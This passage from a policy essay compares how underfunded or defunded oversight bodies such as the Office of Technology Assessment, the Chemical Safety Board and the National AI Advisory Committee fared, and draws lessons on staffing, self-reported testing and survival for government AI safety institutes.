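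There is no similar evidence on deaths. Fatal accidents to workers in Great Britain fell from about 175 in 2010/11 to 135 in 2022/23, while HSE was shrinking, so these totals don't show that the cuts killed workers. Deaths had been falling for decades, as heavy industry declined and machinery got safer, and they might have fallen faster with more inspections. Work-related cancers can take decades to appear, so the effect of fewer checks on dust or chemicals would not be visible yet.

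### What carries over to bodies that test AI

An AI safety body is likely to lose staff over pay faster than the IRS did, because AI companies can outbid a government by much more than accountancy firms can. AI safety bodies are also much smaller. The IRS still had thousands of revenue agents after losing a third of them, but an AI safety body might have only four people who can test whether a model helps with biological weapons. If two of them leave, the body loses half of that capacity, even though its total headcount hardly changes.

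The most difficult work is also likely to shrink first. An AI safety body with too few staff could keep running automated tests on every new model but stop the slow ones, in which specialists spend weeks trying to get past a model's safeguards. Its count of models tested would stay the same. Similarly, the IRS's overall figures did not show that the audit rate fell furthest for the richest taxpayers. A body should therefore publish the number of expert-led tests separately.

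Self-reporting is a particular danger because AI developers already run many of their own safety tests and publish the results. A small body will be tempted to read those results instead of repeating the tests. Southern Water's empty pipes show what can go wrong when a company controls the sample. An AI developer could similarly choose a version of the model, or a way of prompting it, that performs well. The body could guard against this by rerunning a few of each developer's tests, chosen at random so that no developer could know in advance which results it would check.

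Other lessons don't transfer well to AI safety bodies. The IRS can tell Congress that a dollar spent on audits brings in two or three, but an AI safety body's tests bring in no revenue. If its work helps prevent a disaster, no one will see that it did. It will have to rely on smaller results that people can verify, such as the number of serious flaws it led developers to fix before release.

An AI safety body also has far fewer things to inspect. The IRS can audit only a tiny share of tax returns, so it depends on people's fear of being audited. A few companies develop most frontier models, so a body with 100 good specialists and enough access could test nearly all of them. A modest budget therefore goes further, but each missed model also matters more than a missed tax return.

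A falling headcount is weaker evidence of decline at an AI safety body than it was at HSE, because AI can do some of the testing. The IRS's use of automated letters is a reason to check whether the new tools mostly do the simple tests. If they do, the body still needs experts for tests that require judgement.

Recovery time may be the biggest difference. Three years after HSE's grant began to rise, its prosecutions were still falling. Frontier models change within months, so an AI safety body that took three years to rebuild a team would miss several generations of models. Keeping a small group of experienced testers through a bad budget would often be cheaper than hiring and training a new group later.

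The IRS's experience with its 2022 grant is a warning for any body that receives a large temporary sum. The UK institute may be in that position with its extra £120 million. If its ordinary budget does not keep up with pay, managers will have to fill the gap with the extra money, as the IRS did. A founder can make this visible by asking the body to report each year how much of the temporary money went on new work and how much on existing running costs.

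## Expert bodies that kept their law but lost their money or their work

The inspection agencies were large enough to keep working while they shrank for years. A small expert body can stop work in a single budget round, even if its founding law stays in force. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed this way in 1995. The Chemical Safety Board has so far survived six attempts to end its funding, and the National AI Advisory Committee appears to have stopped meeting without any change to its founding law. All three were set up to give advice rather than orders, as most AI safety bodies are.

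### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, after members had complained for years about depending on the executive branch for scientific advice. Its job was to identify the good and bad effects of new technologies early. It set out options for Congress but did not recommend one. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw it, and committee chairs could request studies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* counts about 750 OTA assessments, background papers and other products.

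The Office of Technology Assessment's appropriation grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, nearly a fourfold increase in real terms. Counts of its staff differ, probably because some included contractors. Congress capped employees at 143, while the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment* gives around 200 people in 1995.

Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections after promising to shrink the government, starting with Congress's own staff. They gave the Office of Technology Assessment $3.6 million to close, and its funding ended in February 1996. But Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created the office. The law still sets the director's pay grade and the rules for choosing an oversight board, although the office has had neither a director nor a board for three decades.

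The main argument for closing OTA was duplication. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, admitted that OTA had "done a good job", but said two other agencies serving Congress, GAO and the Congressional Research Service (CRS), could do the same work. Critics also complained that OTA's studies took too long, often 18 months to two years. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said reports often arrived well after Congress had decided.

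Some Republicans also thought the office was biased. The best-known dispute was over its study of President Reagan's planned missile shield. A 1984 paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's independence and quality control but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the shield. Three reviewers chosen by OTA's director defended the study, though the paper called them unsympathetic to missile defence. Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, later said the office had simply reported that the technology would not work as claimed.

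Even if Holt was right, the dispute had given OTA enemies in the party that later controlled its budget. OTA also had few close allies. *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* (Tudor, 2026) suggests reviving the office to help Congress understand AI. But in 2019, Tudor and Justin Warner wrote that OTA had answered mainly to its oversight board, which limited its influence to a narrow group of members.

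OTA's defenders said Congress was losing its own source of technical knowledge. Senator Daniel Inouye argued that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, and that CRS was busy answering members' requests. Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University later added that outside experts were a poor substitute. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, usually recommend a course of action, whereas many members want a trustworthy list of options. University research seldom arrives when Congress needs it.

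As an alternative to closing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), Representative Henry Hyde, a Republican, supported an amendment that would have cut its budget from $22 million to $15 million, removed 50 of its 190 jobs and moved the rest of its work into the Congressional Research Service (CRS). The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that the merger would harm CRS, and the final act did not include it.

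### Who took over, and why the office never reopened

At first, Congress asked the National Academies for more studies, but Congress's use of them soon fell back to its earlier level. GAO published its first technology assessment in November 2002, nearly seven years after OTA closed. By April 2020 it had produced only 16, fewer than one a year. In 2019 GAO set up a science and technology team of 49 people, which it hoped to expand to as many as 140.

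Members of Congress have tried repeatedly to bring OTA back.

| Year | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 and 2003 | House bills to authorise $20 million a year | No action after referral to a subcommittee |
| 2007 | Senate bill to authorise $25 million a year | No action after referral to a committee |
| 2011 to 2018 | Five House amendments to restart the office, most of them for $2.5 million | All rejected, by 179 votes to 223 in 2016 |
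| 2019 | $6 million in a spending bill that the House passed | Left out of the final act |
| 2019, 2022 and 2023 | Bills to rename and modernise the office | None advanced |
| 2025 | Request from 34 representatives for $6 million | No money for the office |
| October 2026 | H.R. 10946, to rename and modernise the office | Not yet law |

The 1972 act is still in force, so Congress could reopen the office by funding it and appointing its board, without passing another law to authorise it. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* reports that the latest bill would require answers to members' technical questions within 14 days and an annual report on how many requests came from each party. These changes respond to the old complaints about delay and bias. But the bill does not appoint the board, and FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’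 tech expertise office is underway* notes that it specifies no funding, so the office could remain closed even if the bill became law.

Attempts to revive OTA failed partly because of distrust. The R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* describes continuing doubts, especially among conservatives, about OTA's methods and political baggage. The budget process was also an obstacle, because supporters of the House amendments had to take the money from something else, such as the upkeep of Congress's buildings. Stopgap laws could not help because they generally continue the previous year's funding, which for OTA was always zero.

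GAO's growing team also made a separate office seem less necessary. Congress had asked the National Academy of Public Administration to study lawmakers' need for scientific advice. In 2019 the academy recommended that GAO and CRS do more, but it did not evaluate reopening OTA. Michael McCord, a member of the study panel, said this was partly because "for 25 years Congress has chosen not to do that".

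Too few members of Congress may have wanted the office badly enough. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) treats weak demand as the central problem for a new OTA. The number of congressional committee staff, who were the office's most important users, fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015. This left fewer people to request outside expertise, even though they needed it more than before.

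### The Chemical Safety Board

Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in 1990 because it was frustrated with how existing agencies investigated major chemical accidents. The board existed in law but had no operating funds for years, and it did not open until January 1998.

The board works out why an accident happened and recommends ways to prevent another, but it cannot fine anyone or make rules. After a toxic leak killed a worker at a DuPont plant in West Virginia in 2010, its investigators blamed poor planning, poor communication and postponed maintenance. According to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026), the board has made more than 1,000 recommendations, and companies, trade associations and state regulators have adopted many of them.

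The Chemical Safety Board has just over 40 employees and $14 million a year, slightly more than Congress gives the US centre for AI. Construction Reporter's *Future of Chemical Safety Board Appears Uncertain Heading into 2026* (2025) says the board handled 586 reports of accidental chemical releases in five years, or about 117 a year. It opens far fewer full investigations, which can take months or years. It has opened eight in West Virginia since 2008.

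President Trump has proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board six times since 2017, according to the trade magazine Safety+Health. He cannot abolish the board himself, so he has asked Congress to stop funding it. The White House says the board duplicates work done by the Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace safety regulator, OSHA. The board's own *Budget Request FY 2027* is for $0 because it presents the president's proposal.

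Congress has refused every time. For fiscal 2026 the House proposed $8.2 million and the Senate $14.4 million, and they settled on $14 million. Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* reports that the bill passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15, although members were voting on a large package, not just the board's funding.

In 2026 a House subcommittee again proposed $8.2 million for the Chemical Safety Board for the following year. On 26 May, an implosion at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killed 11 people, and the board began investigating within a day. Representative Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, who sat on the full committee and whose district includes Longview, promised to fight for the money, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*. Eight days after the implosion, the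 committee approved $14 million, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026).

The disaster probably explains why the House committee changed its figure so quickly, but it cannot fully explain the board's survival, because Congress had already rejected five earlier attempts to close it. The board has also had unusually broad support for a body that investigates industrial accidents. According to Construction Reporter, many members of Congress supported further funding because the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, and the National Society of Professional Engineers opposed closure.

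Chemical companies have reason to support the board because it lets them learn from competitors' accidents and cannot punish them. New accidents also keep adding to the people who use its work, including injured workers, local officials and the members of Congress who represent them.

### Money without enough members

On 5 December 2026 the board was still funded under the stopgap law. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) had released its version of the bill that covers the board, but Congress had not agreed on a final amount. Patty Murray, the committee's expected next chair, represents Washington State, where the Longview disaster happened.

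The more urgent threat is to the board's membership. The law provides for five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, but the board has only two. Both terms are due to expire in February 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board’s effectiveness*. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The CSB’s Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026) states that a single remaining member could approve the budget but not investigation reports or safety recommendations.

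If both members left and nobody replaced them, the board could have $14 million and a full staff of investigators but no way to issue their conclusions. The president could cause this without Congress by nominating no one. Oil & Gas Watch's *Trump administration tries to slash funding for chemical disaster oversight* links leadership vacancies in Trump's first term to a backlog of 14 unfinished investigations in 2021.

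A founder could reduce this risk by letting members stay until their successors arrive, or by letting senior staff publish technical findings when too few members remain to hold a vote.

### The National AI Advisory Committee

The National AI Advisory Committee is a panel of outside experts that advises the US government on AI. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 calls on the commerce secretary to set it up, according to NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*.

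In February 2026, FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* reported that the committee had held no public meeting since Trump took office. It may have held one, because Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025) says the committee voted for a draft report on 28 January 2025, eight days into his term. The report advised the new administration on ten subjects and gave priority to American competitiveness, so the members were trying to be useful to it. There was no sign of a later public meeting by 5 December 2026.

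Members could still be advising officials privately, but without public meetings the committee has lost much of its value to everyone else.

Other panels ended more openly. The Fulcrum reported that members of a federal committee studying responsible government use of AI learned by email in February 2025 that the committee was closing, about four months after it began. Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) cites a *Nature* analysis that found the administration has terminated more than 100 science-focused committees.

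A founding statute does not necessarily protect a panel's members from dismissal. In 2026 the Trump administration dismissed everyone on the National Science Board, which Congress created in 1950, according to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*.

### Who would miss the body, and how cheap it was to end

| Body | Main users | Main opponents | What it takes to stop its work |
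|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | Congressional committees and their staff | Republicans who thought it biased, slow or unnecessary | A decision by Congress not to fund it |
| Chemical Safety Board | Chemical companies, engineers, workers, regulators and communities near plants | The Trump White House | A decision by Congress not to fund it, or a president who fills no seats |
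| National AI Advisory Committee | Officials and legislators working on AI | No prominent public campaign against it | No further meetings |

OTA closed and the Chemical Safety Board survived, although both had a statute and a small budget. The clearest difference between them is who used their work. Almost all of OTA's users were inside Congress, so a new majority there could close the office without upsetting a large industry or many voters. The board's users were spread across the country, and the president could not close it without Congress. Timing also mattered, because the Congress of 1995 was unusually determined to cut its own staff.

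Both bodies made enemies by reaching unwelcome conclusions. In 2026 the Chemical Safety Board's two members publicly called the administration's plan to weaken accident-prevention rules "a significant step backwards". This criticism did not cause the White House's original proposals to close the board, which came long before it, but it may make new appointments less likely. A body could make itself safer by avoiding every such dispute, but it would then be of little use.

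The advisory committee was the easiest to silence, since nobody had to vote on a bill or dismiss any staff. The US centre's position is closer to the committee's than to OTA's. It kept its appropriation while the administration stopped its public reports, so a campaign to protect its budget would not have protected that part of its work. Companies also value its private tests more directly than its publications, so they may not object strongly if only the publications stop.

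### Whether the work had become redundant

Ending a body is reasonable if others already do its job just as well. Packard's case against OTA had some merit, because CRS and GAO both had scientific staff. Congress also went nearly seven years without a GAO technology assessment, which suggests that many members did not miss OTA's studies much.

But other agencies were probably not doing the same work as OTA in 1995, since Congress later needed to build that capacity again. GAO had to start with a pilot project, and in 2003 congressional negotiators reported that the ability to assess technology would help key committees deal with complex issues sooner. GAO later planned a team of up to 140 people, almost exactly the size of OTA's permanent staff.

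The redundancy argument is stronger now than it was then, because GAO has the team. A member who wants better technical advice could reasonably prefer expanding that team to opening another office. But that would concentrate the risk of cuts in one agency. In 2025, CSRL's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress* cited proposed cuts to GAO as a reason to revive OTA.

The administration could argue that its own officials and the companies already give it enough advice on AI. If so, it could ask Congress to repeal the law that created the advisory committee, and supporters could then answer the argument in public.

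The case against the Chemical Safety Board is weaker. The EPA and OSHA investigate the same accidents, but mainly to find out whether a company broke existing rules. Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, told WTOP News that the board can examine causes that no rule covers, such as tired workers or a poor safety culture. Congress could move the board's investigators into the EPA and give them the same task, which might save some overheads. But they would then have to judge their own employer's rules, and would probably find it much harder to criticise those rules in public.
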